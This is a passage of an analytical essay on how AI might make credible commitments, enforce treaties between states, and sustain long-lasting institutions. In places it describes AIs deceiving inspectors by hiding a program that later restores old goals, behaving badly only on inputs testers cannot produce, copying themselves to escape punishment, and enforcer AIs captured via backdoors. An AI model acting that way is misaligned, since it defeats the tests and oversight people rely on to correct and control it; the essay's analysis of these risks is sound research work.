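In 2019 Dai returned to merging in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that advanced robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would not need such laws, so people left out of the merger could not rely on them for protection. Dai also argued that a corrigible AI, one that lets people shut it down or change it, probably could not merge with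 an AI that is not corrigible in the same way. This is a problem for states that want to make binding promises through AI, because a government that can change its AI at will can also change it to break a promise.

### Devices that act automatically

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts the ways powerful AI systems might make credible commitments. It judges each method by whether it can express many kinds of promise, whether it works for many kinds of AI, and whether it places little burden on the parties compared with what they stand to gain. None of the methods clearly meets all three criteria.

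| Approach | Why others might believe the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | The parties can read each other's code or goals | Advanced AI may be too messy to read |
| Central arbitrator | A much more capable system checks each party's intentions | Running it may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Network of trust | A party that both sides trust vouches for each to the other | Such links depend on shared history or similar design |
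| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds in a fixed way | It cannot handle complex contracts or surprises |
| Strategic delegation | The delegate's own incentives favour keeping the promise | Others must still be able to trust those incentives |
| Repeated dealing | A cheat loses future business | It fails when one betrayal could eliminate the other party |

An advantage of automatic devices is that other parties do not need to understand the mind of the AI or government that installs them. The Soviet Union, for example, presumably built a nuclear control system that could retaliate based on sensor readings with very little human involvement.

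In principle, such a device could avert the preventive war described earlier. In that example, keeping its promise would leave A with 5.5, while war the following year would be worth 8. Suppose A installs a machine that will destroy 3 units of A's own wealth if A attacks. War is then worth only 5 to A, so B can believe the promise. Any penalty above 2.5 would be enough. B could also make the promise believable by building a machine that does 3 units of damage to A after an attack, even though revenge would by then gain B nothing.

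An AI could also bind itself to a promise by changing its own goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI might make itself strongly dislike breaking its word. Normally an AI has good reason to protect its goals, since a future version with different goals would do less to advance the current ones. But if others can see the change and treat the AI better because of it, the change can still serve the original goals. The AI researcher Omohundro, whom they quote, made a similar point about threats: an AI could deter attacks by acquiring a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off.

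This ability would affect how much others trust an AI that doesn't use it. Miller and colleagues compare the ability to a spell that forces a person to tell the truth. If everyone could cast the spell before a trial, anyone who declined would look guilty. A good reputation might also become less reassuring, because an AI that had just cheated someone could win back trust by modifying itself.

Automatic devices have serious faults. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions that unusual weather has caused false alarms that nearly led to nuclear launches. A device also can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it, and the Soviet Union apparently told outsiders little about its system. More capable AI could help distinguish an attack from an accident and choose a proportionate response. But the device was kept simple so that others could predict what it would do, and the more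 judgement it uses, the harder that becomes.

A machine that penalises its own maker has another problem, because the maker will want to disable it when tempted to break the promise. In the example, A would gain 2.5 by switching the machine off and attacking. B therefore needs the machine to be beyond A's control, which is one reason to consider an enforcer that the parties build together.

### Whether anyone could see the commitment

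Most of these proposals work only if other parties can tell what an AI will do. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody writes down a utility function for them, so there may be no explicit functions to average in a merger. Reading the numbers might reveal little more about an AI's intentions than a brain scan reveals about a person's.

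*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that scientists still can't explain most of what a certain worm's nervous system does, although it has only 302 neurons and they have mapped the connections. A reader's comment on the post questions the comparison, because scientists seem to know which of the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. With an AI, both are available. The post also suggests that people might be better than AI systems at judging each other's honesty, because all humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, while separately trained AI systems might have very different minds.

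One reply is that two AI systems could merge without having explicit utility functions, by jointly training a successor to pursue a compromise. This seems plausible, but they would still have to check what the training had produced. Another reply is that AI systems that can show their goals to others would gain more trade and alliances, so competition would favour them. According to the 2020 post, early advanced systems might be poor at making commitments, while later ones, redesigned to be readable, might be good at it. If so, credible commitments could arrive too late, since the early period may also be when power shifts fastest and states most need them.

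An AI could cheat even if people could read its goals. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that hides a program to restore its original goals later, then sincerely adopts new ones. An inspector who examined the new goals would find them sincere, and the AI itself might not know about the hidden program. Whether people could detect such tricks in real systems is a separate question about verification.

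Some parties might also prefer not to be transparent. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the fields if it is unsure which it faces. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, the AI will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The AI therefore loses the castle half the time, whereas an AI that could lie would leave the attacker unsure and suffer only raids. A state with a secret weakness might refuse transparency for this reason, even if it wanted peace.

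Software may also be harder to punish than people. A person has one body and can't easily hide from the police, but an AI that breaks an agreement might copy itself to computers all over the world. This is a serious problem for agreements that bind only AI systems. It matters less for states, because a penalty could target their territory, factories and power stations, which they can't copy. An AI in hiding would also need a lot of computing power to accomplish much.

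### Threats and the race to commit

Devices that make promises credible can also make threats credible, which could make conflict more likely. The game of chicken shows why. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

A driver who is certain that the other will go straight should swerve, since swerving gets 1 and crashing gets 0. So if one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other should swerve. But both drivers can reason this way, so each wants to throw the wheel out first. If both do it before noticing the other's move, they crash. When neither can see the other's choice in time, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to go straight with probability two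 thirds. They then crash in four games out of nine and average about 1.67 each, just over half of what they would get if both swerved.

AI systems that change their own goals could run into the same problem. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two parties must agree on how to split $100, or they both get nothing. An AI that has visibly made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both parties have done this, they can't agree on a split and get nothing.

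Conditional commitments would be safer. In chicken, each side could submit a program that swerves if the other program is identical and otherwise goes straight. Both would swerve and get 3, and neither could gain by switching to another program. But the two sides must first agree on which deal to enforce. If one AI has committed itself to an equal split and the other to 60–40, each may treat the other as a cheat and punish it. Tennenholtz's result doesn't help them choose, because programs can sustain either split.

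An AI might also protect itself by becoming unwilling to give in to threats. Miller and colleagues think this would be hard to do well because blackmail is hard to define. Demanding $80 out of $100 looks like blackmail, but it is difficult to say exactly how that differs from asking for $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives an optimistic argument that sophisticated verification should help people who want to trade or make peace more than it helps extortionists. Checking a complicated commitment takes work from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper, for example, can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The post makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but can't represent a complex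 trade agreement. This exception is worrying because credible threats may become available well before credible treaties. States already know how to build simple devices, but nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI's intentions readable.

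## The case for treaties enforced by a jointly built AI

An AI built to punish a state for breaking a promise is useless if that state can switch it off. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a speculative proposal that might avoid this problem: rival states jointly build and arm an AI that neither of them controls, designed to uphold their compromise. If designers can give an AI any goal they like, keeping the agreement no longer has to depend on what the states later want.

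A treaty AI could bring very large benefits by holding a rising power to its promises. This might avert the kind of preventive war known as "Thucydides' Trap". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that rapid technological change could set off such a war.

### Two designs

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two ways AI could enforce a treaty between two nations. The nations could verifiably constrain their own automated militaries to obey the treaty, or a separate "treaty bot" could enforce it.

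Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes the first design in more detail. A single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. The power then either lets the AGI run the country or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. Two countries could do much the same with a treaty, as long as each can verify that all the military and police AI in both countries follows the treaty.

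With this design, no country has to give its weapons to another. Its own automated army would refuse any order that broke the treaty. But the restriction covers only automated forces, so a country could still cheat if it had human pilots and missile crews. A country could also adopt a weaker version alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to dominate other countries. One option it considers is writing respect for sovereignty into the document that sets out how US AI should behave. It adds that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and that several countries acting together may have stronger options.

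A separate treaty bot could also deal with human armies, but it would need enough force to defeat a state that broke the treaty. The two states would first agree on terms, including what counts as a breach and how the AI should respond. Engineers from both states would then build and inspect the system together. Finally, both states would give the AI weapons or policing powers and reduce their own forces.

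The handover is difficult because the AI can't enforce the treaty until it has received enough military force. Suppose states A and B each have 100 units of force and each give the AI 10 units per round. After three rounds, each state has 70 units and the AI has 60, so it can't overpower either of them. It can defeat one state after the fourth round (80 against 60), and both together only after the sixth (120 against 80). Until the fourth round, the treaty depends on the parties' willingness to keep it, much as arms control does today. They could shorten this period by each giving up 34 units at once, but they would then be trusting an untested machine with about a third of their forces.

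No treaty can say what to do in every situation, and an AI would handle the gaps better than the simple automatic devices that states can already build. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could help with such incomplete contracts by acting on complex conditions. For example, if a treaty banned space weapons and one side launched a repair craft that could also ram satellites, a treaty AI could judge whether the launch was a breach.

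### Capturing the enforcer

States have tried to set up an armed enforcer before. The United Nations Charter of 1945 called on members to sign agreements making troops available to the Security Council. The great powers could not agree on the size and make-up of the force, the talks had stalled by 1948, and no state has ever signed such an agreement.

One reason to fear a world police force is that someone might capture it and use it for their own ends. In the example above, a state that secretly controlled the enforcer would command 110 units against its rival's 90 after one round, and 160 against 40 after six. The temptation to capture the enforcer therefore grows as it becomes better able to enforce the treaty.

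A human force can be influenced in many ways. Its soldiers can be swayed through their nationalities and families, its officers may take bribes, and member states can threaten to withhold money. Its commander might also decide to use it to take over the world.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons why AI could eventually be more dependable than people. If designers knew how to instil goals, they could build a system that cares only about the intended one, while nearly all humans also want things like survival and status. They could also test the system in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones meant to provoke bad behaviour. For example, they could present a treaty AI with a thousand realistic bribes and forged orders before arming it, which nobody could do with a human general. Finally, they might be able to read the AI's thoughts.

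All this assumes skills that AI developers don't yet have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can adjust an AI's internal numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. A treaty AI would also need something very close to the capacity to disempower humanity, and the paper argues that current training methods don't produce agents that people could trust with that capacity.

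Replacing soldiers with software also creates new ways to capture the force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several for automated militaries in general, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, political subversion and cyberattacks. The attackers could be foreign enemies, employees of the companies that built the system, or leaders already in office. A cyberattack is especially attractive because it can transfer control of the weapons from the victim to the attacker. If every part of the treaty AI ran the same software, one flaw could hand over the entire force, whereas an officer bribed in a human army may find that the troops refuse to follow.

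The parties could reduce this risk by requiring two separately built systems to agree before any weapon fires. But a state that had secretly corrupted just one of them could then block enforcement against itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action.

They could also give the enforcer less to do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using devices added to AI chips in place of a third party, because it is hard to find one that all the major powers would trust. The devices would sit in enclosures built to resist tampering, even by determined states, and could enforce agreed rules automatically. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also describes a milder arrangement in which the chips only verify compliance and states retaliate against violations. Someone who captured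 these devices could seriously damage a country's AI industry but would not control any missiles. The devices seem a more realistic first project than an armed AI, though they could not stop an invasion by an ordinary army.

### Whether AI systems could construct the deal

The optimistic case for treaty AI depends on AI systems being able to construct a workable deal and on people trusting those systems enough to accept it. People would not have to understand every detail, just as most citizens have never read the treaties that bind their countries.

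Parties with incompatible goals could still reach a deal by agreeing to a weighted lottery, like the one Powell suggested for a disputed throne. This argument fails if the parties value each other's losses, because some of the damage from a war then benefits them.

In the first bargaining example, both sides preferred any share for A between 8 and 10 to war. Suppose now that each side values a loss of 1 to the other as much as a gain of 0.5 to itself. The range shrinks to between about 8.7 and 9.3. If each side values the other's loss as much as an equal gain of its own, the range disappears and no treaty can improve on war for both.

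Optimists are probably right that parties this spiteful are a contrived case, but milder versions are common in disputes between great powers. A state that cares about its relative military strength benefits when its rival loses a fleet, even if it bears the rival no ill will. Such concerns would usually narrow the range of deals both sides would accept without eliminating it, but two sides that are bluffing are more likely to fail to find a deal when the range is narrow.

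The parties will also never be completely sure that the treaty AI is sound. One side might have sabotaged its training in a way that inspectors can't see, and the inspectors' tools need checking too. Optimists answer that a deal only has to be better than the alternative. In the earlier example of shifting power, B could get 4 by fighting at once, and A offered it a lasting share of 4.5. Suppose B would end up with nothing if the treaty AI were secretly loyal to A. B should still accept if it puts the chance of this below 11%. If A raises the offer to 5, B can tolerate a risk of up to 20%. So a stronger party could make up for some of the doubt by offering better terms.

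### Whether leaders would accept it

It is hard to imagine a president today handing weapons to a machine. Optimists reply that armies and economies will be heavily automated by the time the question arises. They expect that leaders will already trust AI with critical functions, and that the same systems will explain why the deal is better than war or a hopeless military disadvantage.

This reply underestimates the difficulty. A leader trusts a national AI partly because it works for the leader's own side, whereas a treaty AI would have to attack that side's bases if that side cheated. Leaders would also have to rule out that their AI advisers recommend the treaty because it suits the AI systems.

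Some treaties might not need an enforcer. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that no state would want to build it if it had even limited trust that others weren't doing so. If leaders came to believe this, fear of a race might be enough to make them keep a treaty against building it. But a state that expected to control its superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat, and the argument doesn't extend to treaties over territory or resources, where a state clearly gains by cheating.

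### Whether small agreements would grow

The treaty AI could start with small agreements. Optimists expect these to lead to larger ones, perhaps very quickly, until the parties have permanently given up the option of fighting. They reason that if some settlement is acceptable to everyone, everyone should prefer making it permanent to leaving it open to future challenge.

*AGI and Lock-in* also expects stability to grow in stages. An institution could first make itself secure for a few decades, then extend this to centuries as its technology improves and its members decide what they want to preserve. This is plausible for an actor that already dominates, but less so for rivals, because either of them can withdraw between stages.

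The history of arms control is discouraging. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union over a comprehensive nuclear test ban could be summed up in the number of on-site inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a partial ban that still allowed underground tests. A comprehensive treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further, eliminating a whole class of weapons under intrusive inspections, but it collapsed in 2019.

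Optimists can answer that none of these treaties had an enforcer. But the first small AI treaties would not have a strong one either, as the example of gradual disarmament shows. They would have to depend on goodwill and fear of retaliation until the enforcer was powerful enough.

Expecting an agreement to grow could also make the first step harder. If both sides believe that a modest agreement will lead to a permanent settlement, they will bargain over it as fiercely as over the settlement itself. A party that expects to become stronger may prefer to wait, unless its rival can credibly threaten to attack in the meantime. Small agreements can also become obstacles. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) suggests that a grand bargain may be too ambitious, but warns that focusing only on what the two countries can agree on today could lock them into rules that become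 obsolete as the technology changes.

### The American and European precedents

The American federation is the closest precedent for rivals creating an armed enforcer over themselves. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money, which they often failed to send. The Constitution that replaced the Articles in 1789 let the federal government collect taxes and raise its own army.

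The thirteen states had advantages that the United States and China lack. They had just won a war together, they shared much of their law and language, and they feared the same European empires. Even so, eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861. The federal government, which enforced the arrangement, had an army of only about 16,000 soldiers and was too weak to deter them. It survived, but the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

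The southern states seceded after a party hostile to the expansion of slavery won control of the federal government in an election. In effect, they feared that their opponents now controlled the enforcer. A treaty AI with fixed goals is meant to prevent this fear, since no election could change whom it serves. But the parties would then need some other way to correct terms that turned out badly.

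The European Union is better evidence that agreements can grow. It began in 1951, when six countries agreed to pool control of coal and steel, the industries their armies depended on. Over the following decades, the members added a common market, a court whose rulings bind them, and, for most members, a shared currency.

This growth largely did not extend to military power. The French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army in 1954, and the Union still doesn't have one. It enforces its rules mainly through courts and money. When Hungary refused to pay a fine imposed in 2024 over its asylum rules, the European Commission deducted the amount from the country's European funds. Britain left in 2020, and nobody tried to stop it by force. American troops and nuclear weapons also protected most members throughout, so they never had to rely on one another alone for their defence. The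 Union's history therefore suggests that trade rules and shared institutions can expand, but it gives reason to doubt that rivals will go on to surrender their armies.

### A joint laboratory

A shared AI laboratory would be a modern counterpart to the pooling of coal and steel. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab called "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to the lab so that it remained the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a superb model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

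Goldstein and Salib prefer building AI jointly to disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up civilian benefits such as cures and economic growth. Scrapping missiles, by contrast, frees money for things like hospitals. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so sharing one is easy. But neither country could trust a mere promise to share, because the other could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. If the joint lab is always ahead, each country knows it has access to the best model.

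*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* makes a similar proposal because of the danger of pre-emptive attack. It argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became militarily decisive, which gives rivals a reason to strike early, and that a shared programme under multilateral oversight would make an early strike less tempting.

At the lab, both sides would build and inspect a system together, which is one part of the treaty AI plan, but neither would have to give up any weapons. That makes the lab much easier to accept than an armed enforcer, but it doesn't remove the commitment problem. A country could send its researchers to the lab, bring home everything they learned, and use a hidden data centre to improve the joint model a little further. The secret project would not have to match the lab's total effort, because it would start from the lab's latest results. Someone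 would also have to enforce the promise to divide computing power equally, and Goldstein and Salib propose no enforcer.

Diplomacy is still far from either proposal. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The US treasury secretary described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before talks planned for that September, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but advised against expecting a treaty.

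## The case that AI-run institutions could last for ages, and the case that they would decay

An agreement enforced by AI can last only as long as its enforcer. If a treaty AI's goals changed after fifty years, or a new weapon made it obsolete, the parties would again be unable to rely on each other to keep the agreement, and they might no longer have armies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

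An AI-run institution would have to preserve a detailed statement of its goal, carry it out faithfully, and prevent anything from disrupting its work. The goal might be a ban on certain weapons, a rule that future decisions be democratic, reverence for a particular religion, or a compromise between rivals. The argument that such an institution could last for ages holds only if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It is mainly an argument about what is feasible, and much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

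### Why earlier regimes fell

Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but Aten, and built monuments and gave them names meaning that they would stand forever. After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and pulled down many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of this kind of failure and argue that AGI could help remove each one.

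One threat to a regime's survival is foreign interference. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this weak evidence about the future, because the technology to run one is so recent.

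Institutions also change through succession, since new leaders often have different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems would not age, and keeping copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

New technology can also change what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were already dominant, because a new invention would be unlikely to let a powerless group overtake it.

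The last cause is rebellion. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. A regime that replaced them with AI loyal to its goal would not depend on them, and if it were strong enough, it could also defeat a rebellion by everyone else.

Removing just one of these causes would not make an institution last much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing disappeared. Suppose a regime faces four separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year. It would have even odds of lasting 17 years, and removing one danger would raise this only to 23 years. The case for extreme durability therefore depends on removing nearly all the dangers.

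### Storing the goal without errors

A written constitution preserves its founders' words but little of their judgement. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask the people who wrote it what they think about organ transplants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders could instead store a mind, such as an emulation (a detailed digital copy of a human brain) or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could start it up and ask for its opinion.

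Digital error correction could protect this mind from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose three independent copies each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 1% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability is about 0.001%. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, so high reliability takes fairly few copies.

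The same method works for storage. Suppose each bit, a single 0 or 1, has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. An unprotected bit would have about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. Suppose instead that the institution keeps five copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value each day. A petabyte of data, or 8 million billion bits, would then have about a 0.003% chance of containing any errors after a billion years, provided somebody kept replacing the worn-out hardware.

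Calculations need protection too, because small errors can build up from one step to the next. Repeating each part on separate hardware and passing on the most common result solves this. A calculation of *w* steps then takes roughly *w* × log *w* steps, which is practical even for very long calculations.

These numbers assume that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits one building will destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would need to spread its copies around the world. But distance does not help if the copies share a flaw. Suppose any mind of this design would abandon its goal on hearing a certain argument, and that the argument comes up in 0.1% of cases. Three copies that also make independent mistakes 1% of the time would then reach a wrong majority in about 0.13% of cases, and five in about 0.101%. Even a million copies would be wrong 0.1% of the time, because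 they would all make the same mistake. Error correction would also preserve the flaw along with the goal.

Systems with different designs would share fewer flaws. But they might understand the goal differently, and the institution would need a way to settle their disagreements.

### Keeping an AI faithful to the goal

The founders would first have to give an AI the right goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a fairly easy version of this task could be enough for a durable institution. The institution would need only human-level AI. If it were already dominant, it could ban rival systems, which would let it use very slow and expensive methods to check its own. Its AI could also make some mistakes. For example, a system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge a few unusual cases and still stop every flagrant use.

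The harder problem is value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals of a person, AI system or institution. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a correctly running AI can still change as it learns. A treaty AI would have to keep learning, because it would face weapons and political arrangements that its makers never imagined. This learning could change its goal unless the goal were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience can shift, and AGI's values might be similar.

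The concepts a goal depends on can change even if its wording never does. For example, a ban on attacking a country's citizens could become unclear if people could copy themselves.

A simple safeguard is to reset each AI regularly to a state that its makers have tested thoroughly. This suits short, routine tasks, but the AI loses whatever it has learned since the last reset. For jobs that need years of experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced AI and block catastrophic actions, although they might not be able to judge everything it did. In research, the supervisors would have to approve every new idea, which could slow progress greatly. Constant resetting and testing might also be seriously wrong if AI systems have interests that matter morally. *AGI and Lock-in* raises this problem but does not try to resolve it.

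For important or unfamiliar decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of its original AI. This copy would not have drifted, but it would need to be briefed on recent events, and whoever briefed it could influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways, letting some of them advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the decision. This would take time and computing power, and some arbitrariness would remain. If the institution relied on one official interpreter, a single failure could also mislead the whole institution.

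An objection from the original copy would not prove that the newer AI had drifted. A surgeon from 1800 would probably object if told that doctors now deliberately poison cancer patients. Almost any good decision can sound terrible in a summary that leaves out something important. The original copy would need to be very sure before it overruled the better-informed newer AI, and a cunning AI could exploit that caution.

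The institution could also test its AI systems in simulated crises to see whether they stay loyal. Testers who are at least as capable as the system should notice most clues that would reveal the test. But a system could plan to misbehave only when it receives an input the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. To catch this, the institution would have to watch the system closely whenever such an input appeared, or be able to interpret its internal reasoning.

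The most drastic safeguard is to limit inquiry. The institution could train weaker AI systems to recognise and block an argument that kept corrupting its main ones. It could also ban philosophical investigation, or halt technological progress so that new dilemmas rarely arose. Incoherent values could then survive because nobody would be free to examine them. But the institution could never correct its founders' moral mistakes. If it halted technology too early, it might also be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

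Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would choose to stagnate, but the option matters a great deal to their case because it is much easier to believe that an institution could avoid drift for a million years if it had stopped learning.

### Disasters, rivals and the required odds

A disaster or an enemy could still destroy an institution that stayed faithful to its goal. Natural disasters seem manageable. They could threaten civilisation everywhere mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for a few years, and an AI-run institution could prepare for that by using energy sources that don't depend on the sun. The sun's expansion will end life on Earth in a few billion years, so an institution would have to spread into space to last longer than that.

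The institution would have to monitor human and AI rivals and stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its economic or military strength, or settling parts of space outside its control. It could do this if it were already dominant, but critics dispute that assumption. Aliens might be just as powerful, but *AGI and Lock-in* cites models in which humanity probably won't encounter any for billions of years.

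Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid, but are somewhat less certain about faithful execution. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have identified every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. They are more cautious about a trillion years. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society that stays stable for that long is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

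An institution with a 1% risk of failing each year has even odds of lasting about 69 years. For even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly risk *q* must satisfy (1 − *q*)<sup>1,000,000</sup> = 0.5, which makes *q* about 7 in 10 million. For a trillion years, *q* is about 7 in 10 trillion. That risk has to include every possible cause of failure, even those nobody has thought of.

Most treaties don't need to last millions of years. A treaty with a 1 in 10,000 risk of collapse each year would have a 99% chance of surviving for a century. That would be a remarkable achievement in arms control, and people can think it feasible without accepting that any institution could last for millions of years.

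But AGI might also make it harder for institutions to last even a century, because faster thinking could speed up wars and shifts in power. If events moved a thousand times faster, a social order with a 1% chance of collapsing in an ordinary year would almost certainly collapse within one calendar year. Finnveden and colleagues argue that leaders might therefore need much more stable institutions just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had set up automated enforcement and regular checks of essential AI systems, making institutions even more stable might take little extra effort.

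### MacAskill's constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill sketches this argument in four steps. First, a dominant power would train an AGI to enforce a constitution. Second, it would give the AGI the means to do so, as in the treaty design based on automated armies. Third, it would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. Finally, it would reload the original AGI to check that the systems doing the daily work still had the right goal.

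MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the American constitution. But within two years of the constitution taking effect, Hamilton proposed a national bank and Madison told Congress that it was unconstitutional. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating another national bank, which his younger self might have blocked. A single stored AGI would at least give one interpretation, but its judgements would depend heavily on when the institution's founders stored it and whom they had consulted.

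A country could also follow these steps within its own borders. The result would shape the far future only if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power.

MacAskill thinks society could settle down despite its past upheavals, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. One reason is that each generation could choose the values of the next. After AGI, most new minds will probably be AI systems whose designers decide what they want, so a dictator could have a population designed to be loyal and would not need to suppress it.

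Still, MacAskill thinks this century will settle only part of how well the future goes. He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third, and that most of this reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Hanson's case for decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life would bring stable values. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) responds to an earlier book by MacAskill that made similar claims. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change a great deal, as do people's values during their lives. Software can last forever in principle, yet it also changes and breaks down. Hanson sees many reasons to doubt that an AGI's values could sit in a separate module, unaffected by anything it learns.

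A power with stable values would also have to take over the world. Hanson thinks the only plausible way the book gives for this to happen is that a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. Even a power that took over the world would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

Those who think AI-run institutions could last can reasonably answer some of these examples by pointing out that firms and nations depend on people who die, resign and have other ambitions, and that they cannot consult an exact copy of their founders. The comparison with software is harder to dismiss, because an AI-run institution would be made of software.

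In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how software decays. As programmers adapt a program to new hardware and demands, they connect parts that used to be separate, which makes each further change harder. Tidying up the program helps for a while, but its owners almost always end up replacing it. Legal systems also become more tangled and harder to change. The emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified for this reason.

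Change causes this kind of decay. A program that did the same job on the same type of machine forever would need few alterations. An institution could therefore avoid much of the decay by refusing to adapt, but then unexpected events would endanger it. If it kept adapting, it would accumulate complications as other software does. AGI might ease this dilemma by making it easy to rebuild the whole system every few decades and compare it with the original, but each rebuild could alter the goal by mistake.

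Hanson's evidence about companies is mixed. He cites one study which found that a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age, and another which found that older firms grow more slowly. Slow growth is dangerous for a company because competitors can overtake it. A world government without competitors might become sluggish and survive anyway. But even an institution that didn't weaken with age would fall far short of a million years unless its chance of dying each year were tiny.

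Industries with many firms also tend to innovate much more than those with very few, from which Hanson infers that the whole world might stagnate under global governance. This is a good reason to worry about living under such an institution, but it doesn't show that the institution would collapse. Empires are a better precedent for collapse, since they have consistently risen and fallen. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would decay as empires have, but presents this as a risk people should weigh. He also warns that central powers could make values settle sooner, so he does not regard lock-in as impossible.

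### Whether competition would end

Karnofsky (2021) finds lock-in plausible, but *Weak point in "most important century"* discusses it as one of the weakest points in his series of essays arguing that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history. He calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

Karnofsky agrees that technology could remove many sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor what is happening. In an extreme case, digital people could live in a virtual world programmed to reset whenever an important feature changed. Governments might also lose interest in reform, because a very advanced society would have less to improve.

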